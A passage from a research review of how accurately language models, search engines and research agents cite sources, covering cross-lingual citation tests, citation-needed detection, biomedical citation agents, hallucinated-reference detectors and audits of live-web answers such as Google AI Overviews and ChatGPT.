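3. Three other models each pick the document that best supports a sentence. The sentence stays in the test only if at least two of them pick the one o3 cited and an entailment model confirms the support. This left 792 sentences.
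4. The tested model receives the question, the documents, one of these sentences and an opening bracket. Its most probable next token should be the number of the right document.

Each model receives every sentence once with all the documents in English, and once per language with only the cited document translated. The order and content of the documents stay the same. The correct answer is the same as in the English version, so scoring doesn't need a checker that can read Bengali.

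The table gives the percentage of correct citations for the six open models in the test.

| Model | English | French | Arabic | Bengali | Swahili | Average drop, eight languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.4 | 62.9 | 59.5 | 56.6 | 53.0 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6 | 48.4 | 47.6 | 41.3 | 30.4 | 16.5 |
| Aya23-8B | 60.0 | 48.5 | 43.2 | 27.2 | 22.4 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.0 | 76.0 | 72.6 | 65.4 | 54.7 | 12.4 |
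| Gemma-3-27B | 86.2 | 79.0 | 78.4 | 77.9 | 74.0 | 8.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 85.9 | 77.4 | 67.3 | 68.8 | 67.3 | 14.1 |

Accuracy was lower than in English for all 48 combinations of model and language, and all but one of the differences were statistically significant. The drop averaged 13 points overall, with averages by language ranging from 8 for Spanish to 24 for Swahili. Aya23's developers don't list Bengali or Swahili among its languages, which helps explain its large losses there. But Qwen3-8B lost 32 points in Swahili, which it officially supports.

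All six models lost the most accuracy when the translated document was in the middle of the list, where most of them also did worst with English documents.

### Preference or difficulty?

Ki and colleagues call this drop a preference for English, but a model that reads Swahili poorly would show the same drop without any preference. In an additional test that helps separate the two explanations, they translated all the documents and left only the question and the sentence in English, so no English document competed with the right one. The average drop shrank from 13 points to 9, and the drop for Swahili shrank from 24 to 17.

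Most of the drop seems to come from the difficulty of matching an English sentence to a document in another language, and about 4 points from competition with English documents. Ki and colleagues take the drop that remains without English documents as evidence that the preference for English persists, but the model has no English document to prefer in that case.

Results for questions in other languages support this. Ki and colleagues translated the questions and had o3 write new answers in each language. They then compared accuracy when the cited document was in English and when it was in the question's language, with all the other documents in English. Accuracy was higher with the cited document in the question's language in 38 of the 48 combinations, by 3 points on average. If models simply favoured English, they would have been more accurate when the cited document was in English.

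The advantage may be so much smaller than the 13 points for English because the English documents were originals and the others were machine translations, which would help English in both tests. Ki and colleagues also ran a version with questions and documents from MIRACL, a multilingual search dataset based on Wikipedia, in which the documents in the question's language were the originals and the English ones were translations. The question's language had the advantage in all 48 combinations, by an average of between 5 points (Spanish) and 20 points (Bengali).

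Translation quality affects the size of the effect. Among the Google translations, estimated quality barely correlated with citation accuracy. But when Ki and colleagues used another translation program with much worse Arabic, the average drop for Arabic grew from 13 points to 51. English still did better than every other language, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

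### Irrelevant documents in English

In one example, the question is how long the Omo River is. A Korean document gives the length as 760 km, while an English one discusses which rivers join to form the Omo. The models cited the English document, even though it doesn't contain the answer.

To measure how often this happens, Ki and colleagues took 231 English questions from MIRACL and gave the models one relevant and one irrelevant document for each. Human annotators had labelled the documents, and the irrelevant ones were often on the same topic.

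| Relevant document | Irrelevant document | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 89.8% |
| another language | English | 86.2% |
| English | another language | 93.9% |

Translating the relevant document lowered accuracy in 41 of the 48 combinations. The worst case was Aya23 with Swahili, where accuracy fell from 73.6% to 56.7%. Llama-3.3-70B never lost more than 5 points. The models still cited the relevant document 86% of the time when it was in another language, so language changed the choice in only a small share of cases. These figures don't support the claim in the paper's introduction that language influences citations more strongly than relevance does.

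The same thing happened with questions in other languages. Accuracy was generally lowest when the relevant document was in English and the irrelevant one was in the language of the question.

### Correct answers without support

Ki and colleagues tested only sentences that a document was known to support, but a real system also produces answers that none of its documents support. Muller, Wieting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering*, measured how often this happened in CORA, a 2021 system that searched Wikipedia in many languages and gave short answers. CORA did not choose citations, so native speakers judged whether each passage it had read supported its answer. They used Google Translate for passages in other languages. The team collected about 10,000 examples, each labelled by three raters.

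| Share with at least one supporting passage | Bengali | Finnish | Japanese | Russian | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 45.6% | 50.9% | 37.3% | 40.9% | 31.7% |
| Answers that matched the reference | 67.3% | 80.4% | 53.1% | 67.5% | 93.1% |

Between 7% and 47% of the correct answers had no support. Some were lucky guesses, especially on yes/no questions. Others supplied information that the passage lacked. When asked for the mother tongue of the Marma people, CORA correctly answered "Burmese", but its passage on the Burmese language never mentioned the Marma.

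Searching across languages helped little, since only 0.3% to 4.0% of answers were supported by an English passage but by none in the user's own language. Reordering the passages with an entailment model helped more. It raised the share of answers supported by CORA's top-ranked passage from 25.8% to 36.8% on average, where the best possible ordering would have reached 41.3%.

CORA is far weaker than current systems, so these rates are mainly of historical interest. They still show that the languages with the fewest correct answers aren't necessarily those where correct answers most often lack support. Telugu had the lowest overall rate of support but by far the highest rate among correct answers.

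### Deciding which sentences need a citation

Before choosing a source, a system has to determine whether a sentence needs one. On Wikipedia, a statistic about London's economy needs a citation, but a plot summary usually doesn't, because the film is the source. Quaremba, Rechkemmer and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual and Cross-Lingual Citation Needed Detection on Wikipedia for Lower-Resource Languages*, tested whether models can distinguish these cases in 18 languages, which they grouped by how much digital text and data each one has.

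They took sentences from Wikipedia's best articles and labelled a sentence "citation needed" if its paragraph contained a citation, and as not needing one otherwise. Each test set had 500 sentences, half with each label.

The table gives results for GPT-5.2 with the "Verbose" prompt, which lists reasons why a sentence may or may not need a citation. F1 here is the score for the "citation needed" label, not citation F1.

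| Languages | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 83.4 | 80.6% |
| Seven other high-resource languages | 70.5 | 58.9% |
| Five medium-resource languages | 69.2 | 56.0% |
| Five low-resource languages | 67.8 | 53.9% |

Quaremba and colleagues report an F1 of 72.1 for high-resource languages, but that average includes English. When English is counted separately, F1 is 13 points lower for the other high-resource languages than for English, and less than 3 points lower again for low-resource languages. An average over high-resource languages can therefore hide a large gap between English and the others.

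GPT-5.2's scores had little room to fall further in the second drop. A program that labels every sentence "citation needed" would have an F1 of 66.7 and an accuracy of 50%, and the model was already close to that level in several high-resource languages, including German (51.6% accuracy) and Dutch (50.4%). The small second drop therefore doesn't mean that the model handles Armenian almost as well as German.

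The labels may explain much of the drop from English. German editors sometimes put one citation at the end of several paragraphs, and the labelling rule then wrongly marks the earlier paragraphs as not needing one. Fewer than 2% of sentences in the English articles were labelled as not needing a citation, compared with 31% in German and 38% in Dutch. Of the 18 languages, the nine with the largest shares of such sentences (about 20% or more) are also the nine where GPT-5.2 was least accurate. This suggests that editing habits affected the scores at least as much as the amount of text available in each language.

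Tests with smaller models gave similar results. Quaremba and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter Llama models on English sentences and tested them on other English sentences translated into ten medium- and low-resource languages. Accuracy was as high as 87% on the translations, but 15 to 20 points lower on sentences from those languages' own Wikipedias. Differences in the sentences and in citation habits lowered accuracy much more than translation alone did.

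In these experiments, the best version of the Llama model scored 89.7% on English after training on English, but averaged only 65.2% on the ten other languages. Training the same model on each target language instead raised the average to 66.7%, so the transfer gap is about 1.4 points, much smaller than the drop of over 24 points from English. Compared with training on English, training on the target language raised scores by 7 points in Ukrainian and Armenian but lowered them by 11 in Bulgarian, where the results also varied considerably between training runs.

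### A weak citing model or a weak judge?

When an automatic checker scores citations, a low score outside English may be due to errors by the system or by the checker. A checker's error rates may differ between languages, just as TRUE's differed between LFQA and HAGRID. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 10% of supported sentences in English but 30% in Swahili, and is equally accurate on unsupported sentences in both languages. A system whose citations support 75% of its sentences in each language will then score 15 points lower in Swahili.

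In one of Ki and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.3-70B answered English questions from Chinese, Persian and Russian documents, and an automatic evaluator scored the answers. The citations fully supported 34.4% of the sentences when every document was translated into English, but only 13.3% when the Persian documents were left in Persian. The model may have cited Persian documents badly, or the evaluator may have failed to recognise support in them.

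Checkers can work well outside English. Muller and colleagues translated their examples into English and ran an entailment model, apparently the TRUE model, which had an AUROC between 0.95 and 0.96 in all five languages. But they had no English examples for comparison, and their answers were only a few words long. Checkers are also unstable across English datasets, so this result may not hold for long answers.

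Human labels can settle the question if they cover the system's own citations in each language. Annotators who read the language would mark a random sample as supported or not, and the checker would score the same sample. The labels give the real rate of support, and comparing them with the checker's verdicts gives its error rates. With 200 citations per language, a support rate of 75% has a margin of error of about 6 points, which is precise enough to detect a difference as large as the one in the Swahili example. Bilingual annotators should also label some of the same claims and passages in both languages, to check that they apply the same standard.

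This last check is necessary because people's standards can differ too. When Muller and colleagues had English speakers judge translated versions of their examples, the verdicts differed from the native speakers' in 4% to 11% of cases. English speakers accepted a passage describing the United States as "composed of 50 states, a federal district" and various territories as support for the answer that the country has 50 states. Telugu speakers rejected the same passage in translation, perhaps because they were less familiar with what a state is.

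Broad labels are more reliable than detailed ones for judging whether an answer is faithful to its sources. *MEMERAG* (2025), a benchmark for testing automatic judges in five languages, reports how closely three annotators agreed on such labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. With broad labels, agreement was between 0.84 and 0.93 in every language. With detailed labels, it fell to 0.63 in English, 0.30 in Spanish and 0.18 in Hindi. These figures come from only 13 to 31 sentences per language, so the ranking of the languages is uncertain, but agreement fell sharply in all five.

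## Moving from computer science to biomedicine in scholarly citation

Researchers in different fields may use different terms, publish in different journals and have different citing habits. A citation tool tuned on computer science papers may therefore do worse for a biologist. Several recent papers test such tools outside computer science, mostly in biomedicine.

### Naming the missing paper

In the usual test, a system gets a sentence from a published paper with the citation removed and must name the cited paper. For example, one sentence states that a model's decision to refuse a harmful request is "mediated by a single direction", and the cited paper's title contains nearly the same phrase. The system has no list of candidates, so it has to choose search terms, look through the results and pick one paper.

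In *AttriCite*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent for this task from Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters. For each sentence, the agent can take up to five actions, which include searching Semantic Scholar (a large index of academic papers), reading a paper, looking for a phrase in it, and selecting a paper it has found. The agent made eight attempts at each of 350 training sentences. An attempt earned 1 if the agent selected the paper that the author had cited, and 0 otherwise. Training made the agent more likely to act as it had in the successful attempts.

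All the training sentences came from 2024 papers at five computer science conferences. The computer science test has 299 sentences from the same conferences a year later, and the biomedical test has 143 sentences from articles on medical imaging and cancer genomics. The table gives the share of sentences for which each system identified the right paper. The fixed query searches for the first eight content words of the sentence and takes the top result.

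| System | Computer science | Biomedicine | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed query | 35.5% | 25.9% | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 49.4% | 42.9% | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-4B after training (AttriCite) | 59.8% | 54.1% | 5.7 |

Training added 10.4 points in computer science and 11.2 in biomedicine, and removed about a fifth of the errors in each. AttriCite still scored lower in biomedicine than in computer science, but the untrained model and the fixed query dropped even more, so the difference probably reflects harder sentences or poorer search results rather than a lack of biomedical training data. Choi and colleagues treat AttriCite's lower score as a measure of the remaining gap between the fields, but measuring the transfer gap would require a version trained on biomedical sentences.

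The biomedical figures are also less certain. The 143 sentences come from only 59 articles, and the 95% interval for the trained model, based on three runs, is 46% to 62%. About a third of the sentences are from medical imaging, which overlaps with computer vision, so the change of field is smaller than it may seem.

This test counts a citation as correct if it matches the author's, whether or not the cited paper supports the sentence. In an audit of 100 computer science examples, reviewers found that 68 of the cited papers directly supported the sentence and 20 only gave background. For 15 sentences, another paper was also a plausible choice, so the test can mark a good citation as wrong.

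### Finding the paper and selecting it

An agent can fail because its searches never return the right paper, or because it finds the paper and selects another. Its accuracy is therefore

accuracy = share of papers found × share of found papers that it selects

On the computer science test, training raised the share found from 58.6% to 68.1% and the share selected from 84.2% to 87.7%. Better finding alone would have raised accuracy from 49.4% to 57.4%, about 8 points of the 10.4-point gain.

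For the sentence about refusals, the untrained model drifted into searching for psychology and neuroscience papers on decision-making and never found the right paper. The trained model searched for the distinctive words in the sentence and found it immediately. Searching this way doesn't depend on knowing computer science, which may be why the gain carried over to biomedicine. However, the split between finding and selecting papers was measured only in computer science, so the biomedical gain could have a different source.

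Selection errors can be subtle. In one case, the author had cited the second paper on a method for saving computer memory, but the agent chose the first, both before and after training.

### CiteGuard's smaller gain

AttriCite uses the search tools of an earlier agent. *CiteGuard* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) extended an existing agent, CiteAgent, so that it could also search the full text of papers and request the text around a sentence. With GPT-4o, this raised accuracy from 35.4% to 45.1% on CiteME, a set of 130 computer science excerpts. The team then collected 50 new samples, called CiteMulti, and tested both agents on them with Kimi-K2, an open model with a trillion parameters.

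| CiteMulti samples | Number | CiteAgent | CiteGuard | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | 20 | 26.6% | 28.3% | 1.7 |
| Physics and mathematics | 20 | 52.5% | 55.0% | 2.5 |
| Long computer science paragraphs | 10 | 40.0% | 46.6% | 6.6 |
| All | 50 | 39.6% | 42.6% | 3.0 |

Choi and colleagues suggest that the gain was smaller than on CiteME because of shifts between fields and different citation styles. That may be right, but the evidence is weak. With 20 biomedical excerpts and three runs, a gain of 1.7 points is one more correct answer in 60 attempts. The comparison also uses different language models, GPT-4o on CiteME and Kimi-K2 on CiteMulti.

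Another possible reason is that searching inside papers works only when Semantic Scholar has their text. If it has the full text of fewer biomedical papers, CiteGuard's extra tools would help less in biomedicine.

CiteGuard's 28.3% in biomedicine is also far below the 42.9% that the much smaller Qwen3-4B reached on AttriCite's biomedical test without training. The choice of test sentences probably explains much of this. AttriCite includes a sentence only if a simple query made from its words returned the cited paper among the top 20 results, while CiteMulti's biomedical excerpts were only checked to make sure the cited paper was in Semantic Scholar. With 20 excerpts, chance could also account for part of the difference.

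### Detecting false references

*Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) presents CiteTracer, a detector that checks whether a reference describes a real publication, not whether it fits the sentence that cites it. CiteTracer looks for each reference in eight academic databases and on the web, compares details such as the title, authors and year, and labels the reference real, hallucinated or uncertain. It correctly labelled 97.6% of 2,450 computer science references and, without any changes, 97.5% of 1,000 biomedical ones.

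This is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks, because the biomedical set has new names and journals but the same kinds of error. The team built both test sets by altering real references with the same rules. One rule changes the year by up to five years, another swaps the journal or conference for a plausible wrong one, and another adds an invented co-author.

The real biomedical references came from PubMed, Europe PMC and bioRxiv. CiteTracer searches the first two, so it could look up many of the references in the same databases where the team had found them. Real references to poorly indexed journals would be a harder test.

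The two sets also seem to differ in difficulty. GPT-5.5's F1 on uncertain references was 43.8 in computer science and 92.8 in biomedicine. If the biomedical set is easier, CiteTracer's nearly equal scores could hide a drop in performance caused by the change of field.

CiteTracer also did well on 957 fabricated references that organisers of two conferences had identified in submissions they rejected, labelling 929 hallucinated and the other 28 uncertain. This set contains no genuine references, so it can't show how often CiteTracer wrongly labels a genuine reference hallucinated. A similar biomedical test would need fabricated references from real manuscripts, mixed with genuine ones that are hard to find.

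### Irrelevant papers in the search results

A search engine that handles a field badly will return more irrelevant papers. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Should I Cite?*, tested the effect of such papers with CiteRAG, a benchmark built from computer science papers. In one task, a model gets ten retrieved papers and a passage with missing references, and lists suggested titles for each gap. The right paper scores 1 at the top of the model's list and 0.05 less for each place further down, and only the first 20 places count.

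The table gives average scores for increasing shares of irrelevant papers among the ten. The team trained the CitationGenerator-30B model on computer science citations.

| Model | No retrieval | 0% irrelevant | 20% | 40% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.069 | 0.121 | 0.099 | 0.102 | 0.078 | 0.064 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.064 | 0.101 | 0.090 | 0.074 | 0.073 | 0.059 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.092 | 0.170 | 0.123 | 0.119 | 0.096 | 0.090 |
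| CitationGenerator-30B | 0.165 | 0.303 | 0.242 | 0.210 | 0.175 | 0.168 |

When 20% of the retrieved papers were irrelevant, the models lost between 30% and 60% of the benefit of retrieval. If having fewer useful papers were the only harm, a loss of about 20% would be more likely, so the irrelevant papers probably also distracted the models. At 80%, most of the benefit was gone. When every paper was irrelevant, the models scored about the same as they did without retrieval.

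Zheng and colleagues describe their trained model as the most robust, saying it kept about 80% of its score when 40% of the papers were irrelevant. But it kept 69% according to the figures in the table, while GPT-5 kept 84%. The trained model still had the highest score at every noise level, but training on citations did not make it less sensitive to bad search results.

### Citing from memory

When a model cites without searching, the quality of its references depends on what it remembers, which varies greatly even within computer science. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models by requesting references in 40 computer science fields and checking whether the titles existed. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the lowest overall rate of invented references, 14.2%, but its rate ranged from 2.6% in computer vision to 52.5% in "Other Computer Science". The average rate across all models ranged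 from 28.8% in language processing to 80.2% in digital libraries.

Models seem to memorize famous papers best. The real references that came up most often were well-known works, and the share of references that were invented rose from 28% among those dated 2000 to 99% among those dated 2025.

The test may overstate both the rates of invented references and the differences between fields. The prompt required an exact number of references, so a model that could produce only five real ones had to invent the rest or return too few. The prompt also named an example paper from the field. In artificial intelligence, Grok 4 invented every reference, mostly by combining titles from the examples. Some differences between fields may therefore come from the choice of examples.

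### How much retrieval helps, and where coverage limits it

Retrieval can eliminate the difference between fields in how often systems invent references. AttriCite can only select papers that its searches return, so it can't invent a reference, although it can still choose the wrong paper. This restriction would also prevent some of the invalid links that research agents put in their reports.

When a model writes the titles itself, retrieval reduces the number of invented references but does not eliminate them. In CiteRAG, the share of invented references fell from 23.7% to 13.8% for GPT-5 and from 17.4% to 4.9% for CitationGenerator-30B. In GhostCite, online search made no consistent difference, but the study used a third-party service that may not have activated each model's full search tools. None of these experiments compared the same model across fields both with and without retrieval,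 so they can't show how much retrieval narrows the differences between fields.

Retrieval also makes the system dependent on the search engine. In one CiteGuard test on computer science excerpts, accuracy fell from 68.1% to 43.1% when the agent searched the preprint server arXiv instead of Semantic Scholar. The drop reflects both narrower coverage and weaker tools, since the arXiv version could not search inside papers or sort them by citation count.

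AttriCite's scores mostly don't reflect gaps in index coverage, because the team removed sentences whose cited papers were hard to find. Suppose an agent names the right paper for 60% of sentences when the index contains every cited paper. If the index lacked a fifth of those papers and the agent did equally well on the rest, its accuracy would fall to 48%, and more training couldn't recover the missing papers.

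Even a paper in the index may be hard to find if it uses another field's vocabulary. *Cross-Pollination Retrieval* (2026) tests searches in which the useful idea comes from a different field. Existing retrievers did badly, and those built for scientific literature did worse on average than general-purpose ones. Searching within a single new field seems easier. In *Navigating Ideation Space* (2026), a retriever trained only on AI papers returned a relevant paper in its top three results for 90% of biomedical queries. BM25 did equally well, so word matching was enough for most of the queries.

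AttriCite's biomedical test also covers a single field, because the agent searched only papers that Semantic Scholar classifies as medicine. A cancer researcher who needs a statistical method from computer science might have to search outside that category.

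## Citations on the live web: search engines and research agents

The questions people ask AI search engines and research agents (systems that run many searches and write a long report) have no answer key, unlike those in tests such as AttriCite's. The systems answer from whatever pages they find.

### What changes outside a benchmark

ALCE gives every system the same frozen collection of passages. A deployed system selects its own web pages, so two runs of the same question may cite different ones. Pages also change or disappear. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* cites a 2024 Pew Research Center finding that a quarter of web pages from 2013 to 2023 were no longer accessible. The questions put to deployed systems are also not filtered to remove those that no page can answer. A single report can contain more than a hundred links.

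Tests on the live web can't be repeated exactly, because running the same program later would return different pages. For this reason, *Verified Misguidance* (2026), which put 11,200 questions to ten models with web search, published the responses for others to rescore.

The audits below measure how well systems cite sources in actual use. They do not show that distribution shift causes the errors, because none measures a transfer gap and outsiders rarely know what a commercial system was tuned on.

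### Working links, unsupported claims

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, built a program that checks the citations in research agents' reports:

1. A parser, which reads the report's formatting rather than its meaning, finds the citations and splits the text into sentences. It recognises numbered references, footnotes and links.
2. The parser assigns each citation to the sentence it follows and to any uncited sentences before it in the same passage.
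3. The program downloads the cited pages.
4. It scores each pair of sentence and page on three measures.

The measures are:

- **Link Works:** the page opens.
- **Relevant Content:** a language model judges whether the page covers the same topic as the sentence, based on up to 5,000 characters of the page.
- **Fact Check:** a language model judges whether the page supports the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence. A missing fact counts as a failure, just as a contradicted one does.

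If a report gives the cost of a new tram line and links to a page that describes the line but not its cost, the citation passes the first two measures and fails the third.

Onweller and colleagues ran 14 models as research agents on questions from two benchmarks. DeepResearch Bench questions require long reports on specialist topics, and BrowseComp questions require facts that are hard to find. The table shows seven of the models.

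| Model | Produced a cited report | Link Works | Relevant Content | Fact Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |

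Citations from the commercial models nearly always link to a working page on the right topic, but the page often doesn't support the sentence that cites it.

The Fact Check scores may be too low, though. When a model puts one citation at the end of a paragraph, the parser applies it to every uncited sentence before it, even if the citation was meant for only some of them. This penalises some writing styles more than others, so it could also affect the ranking. Onweller and colleagues calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but they don't report how often its decisions matched human judgments.

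The sample may also be smaller than the total of 130 questions the paper reports, because success rates such as 83.3% and 96.7% are possible with 30 questions per model, or a multiple of 30, but not with 130.

### More searches, less support

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls, such as searches, two of the models could make. The table gives these two models' Fact Check scores.

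| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

As the number of calls rose from 2 to 150, the scores fell by 62 and 22 percentage points, an average of 42. Link Works and Relevant Content stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, in which a model with many sources mixes up which source each fact came from.

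That is plausible, but a model that searches more may also write a longer report with more detailed claims, which are harder to support. The experiment didn't control report length, so it can't separate the two explanations. Asking for the same number of claims at every setting would help.

The size of the decline is also uncertain, especially for Claude. The paper doesn't give the number of citations at each setting, but Claude's percentages at 50 calls fit a sample of 49, which would have a margin of error of about 14 points. In the main test, the commercial models made between 73 and 211 tool calls, yet GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%, higher than in this test with a limit of 10 calls.

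### Dead links and invented links

A link that doesn't open may point to a page that has disappeared or to one that never existed. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* distinguishes the two cases using the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If a link returns an error or no response, a program looks it up in the archive. It labels the link stale if the archive has a copy from any date, and hallucinated if there is none.

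Some sites block automated visitors, so the program does not count an "access denied" error as a failure. When the team opened 383 such links in a real browser, 99.7% led to sites that were still running.

The archive doesn't contain every page, so the program counts a real page as invented if it disappeared before anyone archived it. The team describes its rates as lower bounds, but this error raises them.

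The first test used reports that the DeepResearch Bench team had already collected from systems released in 2025 or earlier. The table covers seven of the ten systems.

| System | Links | Hallucinated | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
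| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 13.3% | 5.2% |

Together, the two research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight simpler search systems. But Gemini supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' links, and OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than most of the simpler systems. The high combined rate therefore seems to come from Gemini rather than from research agents in general.

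Four OpenAI search models, including the two in the table, had no stale links. The team takes this as a sign that the models wrote the addresses without relying on search results. Another possibility is that the links ended in tracking codes, which can stop an archive lookup from finding the original page.

To compare academic fields, the team put ExpertQA's questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 and collected 168,021 links. The share of links that failed, whether stale or invented, ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. In medicine it was 10.8% overall but differed widely between models, at 17.4% for Claude, 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini.

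These links came from the data each company's search tool returned with the answer, and that data can list many pages the answer never cites. GPT-5.1 averaged 46 links per question. The field rates may therefore reflect the search results more than the citations a reader would see.

The team then gave the three models a tool called urlhealth, which runs the same kind of check while the model is working, so the model can replace bad links before it finishes. On 435 questions, the share of failed links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude. Some of GPT-5.1's improvement may come from a change in which links were counted, since it had only 11 links per question in this test. The tool couldn't classify between 10% and 20% of the links, mostly because of paywalls and blocked access. A browser check of similar links from the earlier test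 found that 11% were dead.

The tool helps only if the model acts on its warnings. The smaller GPT-5-nano kept proposing links the tool had already flagged, in some cases through 14 rounds of correction, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers still failed.

The tool doesn't check whether a cited page supports the claim, so a model could lower its failure rate by replacing a dead link with a working but unrelated page.

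### Google's AI Overviews

Google shows AI Overviews, short cited answers, above its ordinary search results. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) submitted 55,393 trending US searches in 19 categories between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Google returned an overview for 13.7% of all the searches and 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the overviews into 98,020 separate claims. It then compared each claim with the text of all the pages that the overview cited and found that 11.0%, about one in nine, lacked proper support:

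- For 7.0% of the claims, no cited page mentioned the fact.
- For 2.7%, a cited page contradicted it.
- For 1.4%, the cited pages conflicted with each other.

Two annotators reviewed 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.

The share of claims without support was 5% in health, 6% in politics, 8% in science, 23% in jobs and education, and 52% in climate. Many of the climate searches were for weather forecasts, and the forecast pages had often changed by the time the program downloaded them, so overviews that were accurate when Google wrote them looked wrong. Announcements of school closures caused the same problem in jobs and education, where the rate was 12% with those searches excluded.

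The program also didn't download social media posts or videos. If those sources supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the overall rate would fall to about 5.3%. But the check was lenient in that a claim passed if any page cited anywhere in the overview supported it. Half of the searches were about sports, so the 11% may not apply to Google searches in general.

A later audit found much weaker support. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, submitted 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026. They checked 12,175 cited statements with HallOumi, a small model trained to verify claims, which classified 47.1% as supported. HallOumi was stricter than human annotators on a sample of 100 statements, and correcting for this raised the estimate to 56.7%, with an interval from 45% to 69%.

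So about 5% of health claims lacked support in the first audit and over 40% in the second, for the same product. Several differences could contribute:

- **The questions.** The second audit used a benchmark of realistic health conversations, with an average length of 44 words. Support was 52% for the simplest questions and 46% for the most complex. Restricting the analysis to shorter questions did not change the main conclusions, so length is probably not the main reason.
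- **The pages.** Agnoli and colleagues compared each statement with the pages cited for that statement, not with every page in the overview.
- **The checker.** The audits used different models to judge support.
- **The date.** Google may have changed the system in the five months between the audits.

Running both checkers on the same overviews would show how much of the gap comes from the checking.

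Agnoli and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against criteria written by physicians. An overview's accuracy and completeness had almost no correlation (0.01) with the share of its statements that were supported, and overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them. Post-rationalised citations could explain this, but the audit didn't test provenance.

### Testing the API is not testing ChatGPT

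Researchers often test a model through its API, the connection that lets other programs use it, because collecting answers from the chat website is slow and difficult. In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined whether OpenAI's API cites the same pages as ChatGPT. They submitted 80 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, 20 times each to both the API and ChatGPT, using two versions of the model. They also collected five pages of Google results for each question.

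| Source of pages | Share of ChatGPT's cited pages found, GPT-5.3 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pages the API cited | 12.3% | 13.0% |
| All pages the API returned | 22.9% | 22.5% |
| All pages from the API and Google | 28.3% | 26.2% |

Even the API and Google together missed nearly three quarters of the pages that ChatGPT cited, though they found about half of the websites.

Some of the mismatch comes from how a citation is defined. Jiang and colleagues counted pages that ChatGPT had attached to a source as further support, even if users never saw them listed separately. Some comes from ordinary variation between runs. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) measured the overlap (Jaccard similarity) between the sources cited in repeated runs of the same question at about 0.30 for Gemini, 0.40 for OpenAI's SearchGPT and 0.50 for Perplexity. Comparing one set of 20 ChatGPT runs with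 another would show how much of the mismatch is due to the API.

Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, compared ChatGPT with the API version of the same model on 401 multiple-choice questions about safety and social bias. They counted only citations in the text of the answer and pooled three runs from each system. Only 4% of the pages and 7% of the websites appeared in both sets. This is far below the overlap between repeated runs of one system, so chance is unlikely to explain all of the difference, though the comparison is rough because the studies used different questions.

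ChatGPT also rewrites questions before it searches, which can add another shift. In the runs where Jiang and colleagues could see the search terms, neither version searched for the user's exact words. For Chinese questions, ChatGPT searched only in English in more than two thirds of the runs. A test that supplies Chinese documents would miss this step, which can keep Chinese pages from reaching the model.

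An API test is a fair way to evaluate applications that use that API with the same settings, but it can't establish how often ChatGPT's own citations support its answers. Neither study checked whether citations supported the answers, so the API's citations could be better or worse than ChatGPT's. Differences also go beyond citations. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports that seven chatbots were less accurate and less consistent on their websites than through their APIs.

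To audit ChatGPT itself, testers need to collect its answers several times per question and record which model produced each one. In two of Jiang and colleagues' sessions, ChatGPT switched to a different model, after 14 runs in one and 16 in the other.

### Rewarding search agents for their evidence

Developers usually train search agents by rewarding correct final answers, so an agent can earn the full reward by guessing or by checking only part of the question. In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) added a reward for citing the evidence behind each step.

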